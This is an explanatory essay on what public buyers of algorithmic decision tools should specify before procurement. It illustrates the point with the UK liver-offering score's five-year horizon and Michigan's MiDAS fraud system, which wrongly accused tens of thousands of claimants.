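# Governance specifications for AI decision tools: what a buyer must define before procurement

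## What a governance specification is and why it comes before the purchase

A decision-support tool is software that scores, ranks or recommends while a person or office remains formally responsible for the decision. Hospitals use such tools to warn of infections, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and benefit offices to select claims for fraud checks. Governments mostly buy them from companies. *Procuring Public Sector AI*, a guide from Pitt Cyber at the University of Pittsburgh, lists decision-support tools alongside chatbots and smart-city technology as products that American governments now buy. It also explains that AI carries risks that ordinary software does not, because even experts find it opaque, its behaviour depends on its training data, and its outputs can be unpredictable.

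A governance specification is a document the buyer writes before purchasing a tool. It states the tool's objective, its limits, which proxies it must not use, who may override it, what triggers a pause, and what counts as a failed pilot. A city housing department that wants software to rank tenants' repair requests by urgency can illustrate all six.

- *Objective function.* This is the quantity that the tool has to make as large or as small as possible, with its weights, time horizon and affected population. The department might choose the days that tenants in all its buildings wait for repairs over one year, with a day's wait for a gas leak weighing a hundred times as much as a day's wait for a dripping tap.
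- *Unacceptable outcome.* This is a result that no gain elsewhere may buy, in wording that lets staff observe and count it. For the department it could be a report of a gas smell that nobody inspects within 24 hours, however much faster the other repairs become.
- *Unsafe proxy metric.* A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing that matters, and it is unsafe when the two come apart in a way that causes harm. The number of times a tenant has phoned is an unsafe proxy for urgency, because a frail tenant may phone only once about a serious defect.
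- *Override authority.* This is the named power to depart from the tool's output in a single case, with the conditions for using it. The duty inspector may move any request to the top of the queue, provided that she records her reason.
- *Pause trigger.* This is an observable event or threshold that obliges a named person to suspend the tool. If inspectors find two dangerous defects in the tool's lowest band within a month, the head of repairs must switch it off that day and return to the manual queue.
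- *Pilot-failure criterion.* This is a result, chosen before a trial starts, on which the buyer will not proceed to deployment. The department might decide to stop if, over three months, the tool ranks more dangerous defects low than its own clerks do.

### Flags, errors and base rates

Several of these elements end up as numbers, and the numbers need a few terms. Suppose that the repair tool gives every request a score from 0 to 100 and flags each one that reaches 60 as dangerous. The 60 is the threshold. Of 1,000 requests, 50 truly concern a dangerous defect, so the base rate (the share of all cases that truly have the property the tool looks for) is 5 per cent. With invented results, the count might look like this:

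| | Dangerous defect | No dangerous defect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 true positives | 95 false positives | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 false negatives | 855 true negatives | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The tool finds 40 of the 50 dangerous defects and wrongly flags one harmless request in ten. Because harmless requests outnumber dangerous ones by 19 to 1, 95 of its 135 flags, about 70 per cent, are false positives. In a city with a base rate of 20 per cent, the same error rates would produce 160 true positives and 80 false ones, so a third of the flags would be wrong. A city can therefore learn little from a vendor's figures for another city until it knows both base rates.

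Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. If it were set at 80 instead of 60, the tool might flag 25 dangerous requests and 19 harmless ones. Inspectors would make far fewer wasted visits, but 25 dangerous defects would go unflagged instead of 10. The better setting depends on how the department weighs a wasted visit against a missed gas leak, which statistics cannot determine.

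### A new name for scattered contents

"Governance specification" is a name, though not an established one, for content that buyers now spread over several documents or leave out. The World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020), a toolkit for governments, puts the problem statement and the criteria for success and failure in the solicitation, the document in which a public buyer invites offers and states its requirements. It puts the go/no-go decision in a separate risk assessment. The UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* cover benefits and risks under one heading and the governance plan under another. For AI in public spaces, *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes that the contract itself list forbidden uses, audit rights, periodic review and triggers for decommissioning. The closest existing term is probably "governance requirements", which the Institute for Ethical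 AI & Machine Learning carries from the request for proposals through supplier comparison into delivery controls.

Three better-known documents overlap with a governance specification but do not replace it. The first, a technical requirements list, describes the product. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees who handle technology purchases in seven cities and found that the usual review criteria were security, usability, ease of set-up and compatibility with existing systems. Reviewers tend to assume that ordinary software does what its programmers intended, so they did not typically ask whether a tool's predictions were valid. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) adds a taxonomy of interaction requirements that a buyer can procure and verify. Such a list can include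 an override button, but the buyer must also decide who in its organisation may press it and in which cases.

An impact assessment forecasts a system's effects. The World Economic Forum advises buyers to start one before procurement, covering user needs, affected communities and risks such as inaccuracy and bias, but acknowledges that they can't finish it until they know which system they will acquire. The housing department's assessment might identify tenants who speak little English as a group at risk. Its governance specification would then set the number of missed defects in that group at which the head of repairs must stop using the tool.

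Vendor documentation is the seller's account of its own product, and there is some evidence that it can leave out basic information. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 completed AI FactSheets, a form with 23 open questions that a coalition of American state and local governments asks vendors to fill in. Twenty-one reported no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a metric without giving a number. Some vendors answered the performance question with business benefits, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". Answers about training data received the lowest of three possible scores in 22 FactSheets. Vendors did better on intended use, where 16 received the highest score.

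These scores measure how much vendors disclosed, and a vendor that disclosed little may still have a good product. Most readers of the FactSheets could find them in a public registry that also promotes the products, which gives vendors a reason to write favourably. Better disclosure would not close the gap entirely. A privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked vendors for performance figures and then did not know which values were acceptable. Only the buyer can set the acceptable values, and the FactSheet has no place to record them.

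### Where each element becomes expensive to add

City employees tend to follow a standard sequence when a purchase goes through full competition, and the engineering association IEEE has published its own process model, IEEE 3119. For a decision-support tool, the steps are problem definition, solicitation, evaluation, award, pilot, deployment and renewal.

Specifying all six elements during problem definition takes only staff time. Many agencies seem to have skipped this work. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) cites a study in which Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 American states. Most of the agencies had no record of the problem the model was supposed to address or of the measures of success.

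The objective and the forbidden proxies become harder to change once the buyer issues the solicitation, because vendors design and price their offers against its text. A buyer that later changes the objective, or rules out a proxy that half the products rely on, changes who can compete and may have to start again. A buyer that doesn't ask questions at this stage is also likely to miss important information, because vendors seldom volunteer it. One participant interviewed by Johnson and colleagues recalled buying a chatbot without any discussion of the risk that it would give wrong information.

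During evaluation, the buyer scores the offers. In one of the cities, ten employees gave each vendor between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to choose three vendors for a live demonstration. If the score sheet omits an unacceptable outcome, vendors earn no points for preventing it, and adding a criterion after opening the offers is unfair to the bidders. The Open Contracting Partnership, which advises governments on purchasing, lists human oversight mechanisms and escalation procedures among the things to evaluate.

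Override authority and pause triggers are expensive to add after the contract is awarded. The buyer can name the responsible officials at any time, but the contract has to give those officials logs, notice of changes to the model and a right to stop using it without penalty. Contracts can be surprisingly narrow. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

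A pilot-failure criterion loses most of its value if the buyer writes it after the first results arrive. The timing of the pilot matters too. The interviewed cities had to sign contracts before they could use systems behind a vendor's paywall, so any trial came after they had committed to pay. The World Economic Forum describes an alternative in which the trial precedes the main purchase. Under the UK's GovTech Catalyst challenge, five companies received up to £50,000 each to build a prototype in 12 weeks, so the buyer risked at most £50,000 and some time on each prototype. The best two then received up to £500,000 each to develop a product over 12 months.

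A pause trigger is harder to add after deployment, because staff have already built their routines around the tool and perhaps nobody is collecting the measurements the trigger needs. One city wanted to check whether its gunshot-detection system still worked. The vendor shared no performance evaluations and gave no guidance on conducting them, so the department had to devise its own metrics.

Renewal gives the buyer back some bargaining power, though less if leaving the vendor would be costly. It may also come too late, since vendors add AI to products the customer already has. The British trade body techUK reports in *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline*, its summary of a 2026 workshop, that suppliers regularly activate AI inside existing contracts, sometimes without the buyer's knowledge. As with many other AI purchases, there is then no solicitation, and the buyer's own specification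 may be the only document in which it can still set conditions.

### The case for writing it first

A buyer has more bargaining power before award, when the vendor wants the contract and the buyer can still choose a competitor. Afterwards the buyer has to ask for changes from a company it has already agreed to pay. After algorithmic harms surfaced, three of the employees whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed regretted how they had negotiated a contract, and cities often did not renegotiate. *AI Lifecycle Transfer of Governance & Risk Control from Seller to Buyer*, a comment that an outside party submitted to NIST, the US standards institute, describes the same shift in a table. The seller controls training data, algorithms and testing; the buyer takes over at deployment and controls monitoring, input data and use; control returns to the seller with each update. Procurement and contracting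 form the "keystone" between them. The table also gives the seller full control over defining the use case. That is a fair description of what happens when the buyer is passive, but a buyer that writes down its objective first need not accept it.

How much a specification helps depends on whether anyone can refuse the purchase. Rebecca (a pseudonym), a technology director in one of the cities, asked a vendor for basic information about its model's performance and was told it was "proprietary". Because city policy required her approval, she was able to turn the product down. Reviewers in other cities lacked that power, and purchases went ahead even though the vendors had failed to meet the cities' standards. These accounts are recollections from 19 people, mostly in large cities. They suggest that a specification helps a buyer know when to reject a product, but that it helps less when the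 buyer is a small town that needs the product or has only one supplier.

If the buyer does not choose what a tool predicts, which errors are more acceptable and where the threshold lies, the vendor will choose by default. Mulligan and Bamberger give the example of COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending and that Wisconsin courts used in sentencing. When a defendant named Loomis challenged it, the courts could not determine how the program used gender, although state law forbids gender as a sentencing factor. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that the state had ever deliberated on the question, and conclude that it left the choice to the vendor. They infer this from missing records, but the lack of records is itself awkward for a state that had to defend the tool in court. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) similarly argues that private companies in effect make policy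 through design choices.

A default can cause unintended harm. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture disqualified several grocery stores that served East African Muslim communities, relying on a system that searched food-stamp transactions for signs of fraud. Those signs included large purchases minutes apart and payments in whole dollars. A reporter found that the stores' customers often shopped in groups of two or three, ordered meat by the dollar, and might spend $150 on a whole goat to freeze. The system was built on the assumption that fraud looks the same in every community. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that whether to use one model for all shoppers or several is a policy decision. It should be put to the people accountable for the policy.

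A buyer who writes criteria after seeing the results can also choose criteria that the results meet. The repair tool in the table above classified 895 of 1,000 requests correctly, so its supporters can report 89.5 per cent accuracy and add that it found 80 per cent of dangerous defects. Its critics can reply that 70 per cent of its flags were false, and that a tool which flagged nothing would have been 95 per cent accurate. All four figures are correct, but a department that has already paid for the pilot, and perhaps announced it, has an incentive to prefer the supporters' figures. If the department had written in advance that it would stop if more than half of the flags were false, the pilot's results would have ended the purchase.

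Arthur Sidney, an attorney and former congressional chief of staff, applied the case for writing requirements before buying to the power to stop a tool. *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority*, his April 2026 piece in Nextgov, argues that US federal agencies talk about fairness and transparency but leave open who may pause, override or suspend a system when conditions change. He asked for explicit override rights inside the agency, records of who approved a system and who chose to keep relying on it, and contracts that secure logs, change notices and rights to intervene. His second piece, FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, adds that a human reviewer may lack the information, time or institutional support to challenge the output. Both pieces are commentary, and Sidney neither names nor counts agencies that failed in this way, so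 they show that the question is worth asking but not how often agencies leave it unanswered. NIST's playbook similarly warns that unclear responsibilities and chains of command limit the effectiveness of risk management.

Buyers can specify too much too early. The World Economic Forum advises them to describe the problem and leave the solution open, because AI products change quickly and a detailed design can exclude better ones. This objection applies mostly to technical specifications. The housing department can set its limit on uninspected gas smells without deciding which kind of model should do the ranking. A harder objection, which Johnson and colleagues also raise, is that people often cannot foresee an algorithm's harms before it is used on real cases, in which case a list of unacceptable outcomes written before the purchase will be incomplete. The buyer can add to the list when a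 pilot reveals something unexpected, as long as it dates the change, gives the reason and does not also relax a criterion that the tool has just failed.

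## The objective function: the UK liver-offering score

The UK's National Liver Offering Scheme decides which patient on the waiting list gets the first offer of a donated liver. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, introduced it on 20 March 2018. Its own statisticians built the scoring model with a working group of transplant specialists, who are named in NHS Blood and Transplant's launch presentation, *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*. No vendor withheld the formula or the data, so the disputes that followed are mostly about the objective itself.

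### How the score ranks patients

*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes the previous system, in which a liver went to a transplant centre according to geographic zone and the centre chose a patient by estimated need. The current rules are in NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). A liver from an adult donor confirmed dead by brain-stem criteria goes first to super-urgent patients and then to several small groups, such as children with hepatoblastoma, a liver tumour. If none of them takes it, in nine cases out of ten the software calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for every adult on the ordinary list who has a compatible blood group and weighs within 20 kilograms of the donor. The score uses 16 facts about the patient, including age and blood tests, and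 six about the donor. The patient with the highest score gets the offer, and if the surgeon declines, the next patient does.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a methods paper, defines the score as estimated survival over five years with this particular liver, minus estimated survival over five years on the waiting list. Let S_T(t) be the probability that the patient is alive t years after the transplant, and S_W(t) the probability that the same patient is alive after t years without one. Then:

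TBS = ∫₀⁵ [S_T(t) − S_W(t)] dt

Each S is a survival curve, which starts at 1 and falls over time. The area under it up to year five is the number of years the patient can expect to live within that period. If 85 per cent of patients survive five years and the deaths are spread evenly over that time, the area is 5 × (1 + 0.85) / 2, or about 4.6 years. The score is the area between the two curves. The software expresses it in days, so the highest possible score is about 1,826.

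The statisticians estimated both curves with Cox regression, a standard method for calculating how much each characteristic raises or lowers the risk of death. The first version used 4,827 registrations and 3,484 transplants from 2006 to 2012. The waiting-list curve was harder to estimate because most patients have received a transplant, died or left the list within two years, which leaves little data on years three to five. Doctors had also tended to transplant patients when their risk of death was high, so a simple count of those still waiting would have overestimated survival without a transplant. The statisticians corrected for this by reweighting the patients who remained.

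### The five-year horizon and younger patients

Because the count stops at five years, a transplant earns no credit for any day of life after that. The figures below are invented.

| Expected years of life | Patient A, aged 30 | Patient B, aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years, with transplant | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Within 5 years, without | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| **Gain within 5 years** | **1.2** | **2.7** |
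| Within 20 years, with transplant | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| Within 20 years, without | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| **Gain within 20 years** | **11.0** | **8.4** |

With a five-year horizon, B gets the liver because the transplant would give B 986 extra days of life and A only 438. A gets it if the horizon is twenty years, since A then gains 2.6 years more than B. A would probably live through most of the first five years without a transplant, so most of A's gain comes later and is left out of the five-year score.

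The working group began in November 2013 with a request to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from registration. The five-year limit seems to have come from the data. *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* (Narayanan, Wang and colleagues) quotes the developers' explanation that five years of follow-up were readily available and longer follow-up was not. It calls this a mismatch between what a model predicts and what people want to know, a category that also includes predicting cost as a stand-in for medical need. PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic bile-duct disease, warned the health service about the limit three years before launch. Its response, in *New Liver Offering Scheme Proposed* (Walmsley, 2015), agreed with the benefit principle but objected that a five-year cap does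 not reflect the true benefit of a transplant.

The most detailed evidence on age comes from a modelling study of patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023, supplemented with representative synthetic data. Of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the list. Patients aged 25 to 49 and patients aged 60 or over had the same median disease severity, yet the median score was 706 in the younger group and 1,317 in the older. Three-quarters of the younger patients scored below 1,095, while three-quarters of the older ones scored above 1,116. Predicted survival after a transplant was almost the same (1,573 days against 1,599), but predicted survival without one was 861 days for the younger patients and 263 for the older. The American and Eurotransplant schemes, used for comparison, did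 not prioritise by age.

The study modelled priority using one unit's patients and did not count who received livers. It also suggests that a longer horizon would solve only part of the problem. Much of the gap comes from the prediction that older patients die much sooner without a transplant, and the researchers suspected that short follow-up and biased waiting-list data had made such predictions less accurate. If the 263-day prediction is wrong, extending the horizon to twenty years would not correct it.

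Counts of actual transplants show a smaller difference. A companion results paper, also titled *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), covers 1,194 registrations in 2018/19. It reports that 41 per cent of patients aged 17 to 49 received one of the livers in the analysis, against 54 per cent of those aged 60 or over. The share was 51 per cent among those aged 17 to 29. These figures take no account of how ill the patients were, and some younger patients may have received livers that centres allocated outside the ranking. Still, the figures cast doubt on a claim by Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, who told the Financial Times in 2023 that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority however ill they were. The website agediscrimination.info, a secondary source, reported in the same year that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60.

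### Liver cancer and the weight between aims

Patients with liver cancer made up 21 per cent of the 2018/19 registrations, but 12 per cent of transplants and 30 per cent of those who died or became too ill to stay on the list. In a simulation of the score then in use, they ranked first for only 5 per cent of livers. Narayanan and colleagues describe one reason that critics found. Given two otherwise identical patients, the model predicted that the one with cancer would survive longer on the list. The statisticians had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, so nobody could see this absurdity from either set of coefficients alone. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) raised the matter in *The Lancet* in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) replied there in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*.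 According to a reader's summary beneath the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, Prasad and colleagues argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns.

Even a correct model might rank many cancer patients low. In estimates from outside the UK, cancer patients had shorter average survival without a transplant than other patients, but most gained only 0.12 to 1.96 years over five years from a transplant, while most patients without cancer gained 2.48 to 3.45 years. Deciding how many livers cancer patients should receive therefore depends partly on what is fair between the groups, which can't be settled by improving the predictions.

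The working group that revised the score had to face this question. It ran 14 simulations using 559 donors from 2018/19. Some of the choices it compared look trivial, such as which past year's patients a new patient should be assumed to resemble. In the first ten simulations, choices of this kind moved the share of livers for which a cancer patient ranked first from 2 to 24 per cent. Four of the fourteen show what was at stake:

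| Simulation | Deaths or removals | Livers with a cancer patient ranked first | Estimated patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (version then in use) | 49 | 5% | 4,086 |
| 4 | 51 | 3% | 4,131 |
| 10 | 42 | 23% | 3,725 |
| 14 (recommended) | 48 | 15% | 3,886 |

Simulation 4 produced the most patient-years of the fourteen, but the group rejected it for giving cancer patients too little priority. Simulation 10 produced the fewest deaths, but the group rejected it for giving cancer patients too much priority. The version it recommended had one death fewer than the existing version and three times the share for cancer patients, but an estimated 200 fewer patient-years. That figure is rough because the patient-years come from a model. The choice may well have been right, but nobody could have predicted it from the stated aims. The methods paper refers to two primary outcomes but lists three (deaths,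 the cancer share and total life-years), and it gives them no weights.

The revision also affected how livers were distributed by age. Cancer patients tend to be older, and according to the results paper, giving them more livers left fewer for younger patients. In simulation 14, patients aged 17 to 49 received 131 livers, compared with 156 in reality, and patients aged 60 or over received 252, compared with 213. Some of this difference may be because centres do not always follow the ranking. The health service updated the score on 4 October 2022.

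### Deaths on the waiting list, and the review

Allen and colleagues, who include the score's developers, found that waiting-list mortality fell in the first two years and that survival after transplant did not worsen. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, covers a longer period. In the three years before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of adult patients died or became too ill to remain on the list within a year of joining it. The figure was 6 per cent in the scheme's first year, rose to 12 per cent in the pandemic year of 2020/21, and has since been 8 or 9 per cent. The improvement is less clear two years after joining, when the figure was 12 to 14 per cent before the scheme, 9 per cent in its first two years and 11 to 14 per cent since.

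These are before-and-after comparisons, and the scheme switched from regional to national allocation the same day it introduced the score. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this switch, together with a better estimate of need, explains any reduction in deaths. They point out that the cap makes expected survival after a transplant about 4.5 years for most patient groups, so the score mostly ranks people by how soon they would die without a transplant.

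The health service's defence, which agediscrimination.info paraphrases, is that it makes tough choices to save as many lives as possible. The Edinburgh researchers acknowledged that the scheme had evened out mortality across the age range as livers moved from younger to older patients. That is a success if the aim is to prevent deaths on the waiting list. But NHS Blood and Transplant's public description, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, also promises more life-years from transplanted livers, and a five-year count measures those poorly.

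A formal review began around 2024. The British Liver Trust said its purpose was to decide whether the scheme should continue in its current form. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) asked for the concerns about age to be addressed, and the health service presented draft recommendations to patients in September 2025. The allocation policy that took effect on 3 October 2025 still ranks patients by the score. In late 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) wrote that its statisticians were still helping to evaluate and implement any changes the review required. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2026) describes the score as in use.

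### What to write down about an objective

A specification should name the quantity being optimised and its unit. "Help the patients who need it most" could mean choosing the person who would die soonest without a liver, the person who would live longest with one, or the person who would gain the most survival from one. *Chapter 1 Introduction*, from a thesis on the Eurotransplant organ exchange, uses invented candidates to show that these principles select different people. The specification should also state when measurement starts. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* explains that the UK judges its scheme by survival from registration. A scheme judged by survival from transplant could look successful by passing over the sickest patients.

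The specification should state the time *horizon* and the reason for choosing it. The liver policy specifies that scores run to five decimal places but does not mention that they count only five years of survival. Missing data is a weaker justification for a short horizon than it seems. When the statisticians revised the score, too few patients remained on the list after two years, so they built the waiting-list curves from published mortality estimates. A buyer can ask a vendor to use a similar method for a longer horizon, mark the result as less certain, and report how many rankings change.

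The definition of the *population* should state who falls outside it. The liver score does not rank super-urgent patients, and centres choose who receives livers from donors who died after their circulation stopped. In the scheme's first seven and a half years, 2,389 of the 6,623 liver transplants came through offers to patients selected using the score, so a claim about the score's effects directly concerns a little over a third of transplants.

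*Weights* between aims can be simple. Some patients have variant syndromes, which the usual severity score may not capture. The software picks one liver in ten at random and offers it to these patients by waiting time. The 10 per cent reflects their share of registrations, and anyone can check that 491 of 4,910 livers went this way. Cancer patients had no such written share, so the working group had to judge after each simulation whether they were getting too much or too little. Unlike a hard limit, which Michigan's unemployment fraud system lacked, a weight still allows one aim to be traded against another.

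The specification should also record who approved these choices and which later changes need the same approval. The liver policy names its author, the Liver Advisory Group, and the committee that approved it in August 2025. The line between a policy change and routine maintenance is less clear. In May 2023, after discussion in two committees, the health service changed the order of the queue by setting the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero for patients without cancer, although the statisticians had found the effect significant. A buyer should require the approver's signature for any change to the target, horizon or weights, even when the vendor calls it a parameter update.

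Finally, the approver should *test the objective on sample cases* before adopting it. Staff could write twenty pairs of patients who differ in one respect, and the approver could say which of each pair should come first and why, before seeing the scores. A pair that differed only in cancer would have exposed the implausible prediction, and a pair like A and B would have shown the effect of the horizon. Simulated totals are less likely to reveal such problems, because deaths and life-years can both look acceptable while one group does badly. The test does not require access to the code. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, discovered the score's age effect through a web calculator that the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team had built, after staff had repeatedly told her she would not understand the score. Before signing, a buyer can ask the vendor for the same ability to score invented cases.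 The buyer should also repeat the test after every update. In September 2019 an untested change that altered how many patients the liver software named went live alongside updates to the kidney and pancreas schemes, and it took eight days to remove.

### Should a public body leave its aims vague?

A serious objection is that public bodies often leave aims vague because their members cannot agree, and a demand for exact weights could stop them from acting at all. Narayanan and colleagues observe that no committee would want to decide how large a penalty to give patients who drank alcohol. They also cite an American kidney-matching scheme whose developers consulted the public for a decade while a far worse system stayed in place. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* notes that there is still no consensus on whether benefit should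 guide liver allocation at all. Respondents to the survey in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* were split on whether to program an AI with specific objectives or train it on past decisions. Ian Rowe and Varuna Aluvihare both sat on the group that revised the UK score, and then signed opposing letters in *The Lancet*.

A committee that decides case by case can work with a vague aim because its members can weigh youth against urgency differently for each patient, but software cannot rank anyone until somebody has chosen a number. If the committee does not choose the horizon, a statistician will choose it or the available data will determine it, and the result will look like a technical detail. Narayanan and colleagues argue that officials agree more easily when decisions appear data-driven, because that appearance hides such choices. In the liver scheme, this only postponed the argument.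 A patient group raised the issue of the five-year cap in 2015, and the health service was still hearing complaints about age ten years later, after the score had ranked thousands of people.

The reply is stronger for the horizon and the population, which the software needs anyway, than for weights on which people deeply disagree. Even when people disagree, a body can adopt a provisional value without claiming to have settled the matter. A committee divided between a five-year and a twenty-year horizon could approve the five-year one for two years, record the dissent, and require its statisticians to publish how many first offers would have gone to a different patient under the twenty-year horizon.

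## Unacceptable outcomes: Michigan's unemployment fraud system

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to decide automatically whether people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud, and to penalise them. The agency later reversed about 44,000 of the fraud findings from that period. The liver score involved a trade-off between two good aims, but few people would accept more false accusations of fraud in return for higher recoveries. MiDAS had no limit on false accusations.

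### How the state bought MiDAS

The fullest account is in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants. The judge was deciding whether the case could continue, so his account is not a trial verdict.

CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consulting company, helped the state write the solicitation and from about February 2010 ran the office that managed the project. In August 2011 FAST Enterprises, a software company, contracted to adapt GenTAX, a product it already sold. The analytics company SAS supplied a fraud-detection module for unemployment insurance under a separate contract with the state. *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, a press report carried by InsuranceNewsNet, put the cost of MiDAS at $47 million.

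The state's solicitation asked for the automation that went on to cause much of the harm. A later U.S. District Court ruling in the same case quoted the solicitation's demand that the software "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". The software also had to issue a decision based on the existing information when someone failed to return a questionnaire.

CSG urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh, and to offer fewer questionnaire answers that led to a finding of innocence. It also recommended making the questionnaires clearer and having the software only propose decisions, which an examiner would then review. The agency adopted neither of these last two recommendations.

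The agency wrote the rules, which it called logic trees, and FAST turned them into code. FAST had promised that its product would comply with state and federal law, and Michigan law already required the agency's representatives to examine claims. Such a general promise is a weak safeguard because it does not specify which event staff should look for or how many times it is allowed to happen.

### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

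MiDAS compared what employers reported with what claimants had said. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to reply if they had chosen electronic correspondence and 14 if they used paper. Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no means of assessing. If no reply came, the software recorded that the claimant had knowingly deceived the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers produced the same result, even from claimants who wrote that they had not meant to give false information.

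A mismatch could easily have an innocent cause. Northern Express (2025) describes a claimant named Martin, whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She halved each payment and reported the result as her weekly income, while the employer reported what she had actually earned each week. It took her a year and a half to clear her name.

The agency could also create the mismatch itself. When it lacked better information, it followed CSG's advice and spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks of the quarter. For example, a hypothetical worker earns $1,300 a week for the first two weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job, and correctly claims the maximum benefit of $362 for each of the other 11 weeks. Spread evenly, her $2,600 becomes $200 a week, so she appears to have hidden $200 of earnings in each week she claimed. Under the rules of the time, each dollar earned reduced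 the benefit by 40 cents, which makes an apparent overpayment of $80 a week, or $880 over 11 weeks. A fourfold penalty adds $3,520, so she owes $4,400.

After a finding of fraud, MiDAS issued two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, and a list of the sums due. The notices did not explain why the agency believed the claimant had acted intentionally. The penalty was two to four times the overpayment, depending on its size. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, and the notices did not mention that claimants could appeal late for a good reason. If claimants did nothing, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then intercepted their tax refunds. The agency then took money from their wages.

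Many of the accused had little reason to expect a letter, because the agency used MiDAS to look back over six years of claims, some from 2007. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013, and the questionnaire appeared in her online account the following May. She admitted deleting the agency's emails and leaving its letters unread because she was no longer claiming. A year later the agency demanded $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380. Kristen Mendyk's notices went to an address she had left, and the agency collected $5,983.71 from her. She admitted reporting a wrong amount but said it was a mistake.

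Human review was limited. Staff could do every step except generate the questionnaire, but they applied the same logic trees as the system, so a person handling a case with an unanswered questionnaire had to reach the same result. The records in Mendyk's case show status changes seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., beside the word "batch", which marked an automatic step. An agency witness nevertheless testified that an examiner had made the decision. The head of the collection unit had no power to stop collecting, and her staff told callers who disputed a finding to hang up and call customer service.

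### What the reviews found

The state reviewed its own decisions in stages:

| Review | Fraud findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer, first results (January 2017) | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
| Some staff involvement, interim results (May 2017) | 14,454 | 6,872 (47.5%) |
| Decided by computer, final results (August 2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
| All cases, final results (August 2017) | 62,784 | about 44,000 (70%) |

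The first row comes from the Associated Press (2017) and the second from the agency's release, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Michigan Public (2017) published the final figures for computer decisions, and the Associated Press reported the overall total. The final review left out cases that claimants had appealed.

The well-known "93 per cent error rate" is the share of reviewed accusations that the state withdrew. It corresponds to the 95 false flags out of 135 in the repair example, and it doesn't measure how many honest claimants MiDAS did not flag or how much fraud it missed. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the claimant had received the right amount. Reviewers asked first whether the claimant had been overpaid and then whether the claimant had intended fraud, so someone like Mendyk could owe money and still be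 innocent of fraud.

Perhaps more troubling, the final totals imply that the state also reversed a little over 40 per cent of the cases with staff involvement. In the interim results, averaged quarterly wages contributed to 72 per cent of the reversals. A person who checks a case against weekly earnings invented this way will often confirm the error.

Signs of trouble had appeared earlier. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to a state audit that FOX 17 covered in *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), a second-hand summary by Open Minds, reports that judges upheld only 8 per cent of the fraud findings that claimants appealed. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the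 fraud logic trees and that nobody acted on his advice. But he and a colleague also investigated a complaint that the agency was treating all overpayments as fraud, and concluded that it was not. An agreed count of reversed findings would have given them firmer evidence.

The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after staff told her that the software was finding fraud too often. The following month, the US Department of Labor told her that an automated system is not allowed to make fraud decisions. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations.

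### The rulings, the settlement and the replacement

Claimants had mixed success in court. The first federal case ended in a settlement under which the state suspended collection and reviewed the findings. In *Cahoo*, the district court refused to dismiss the claims against FAST and CSG, although both argued that the agency had made the decisions. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled for the agency's supervisors. It found that the claimants had not shown that the procedures violated any clearly established law, according to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

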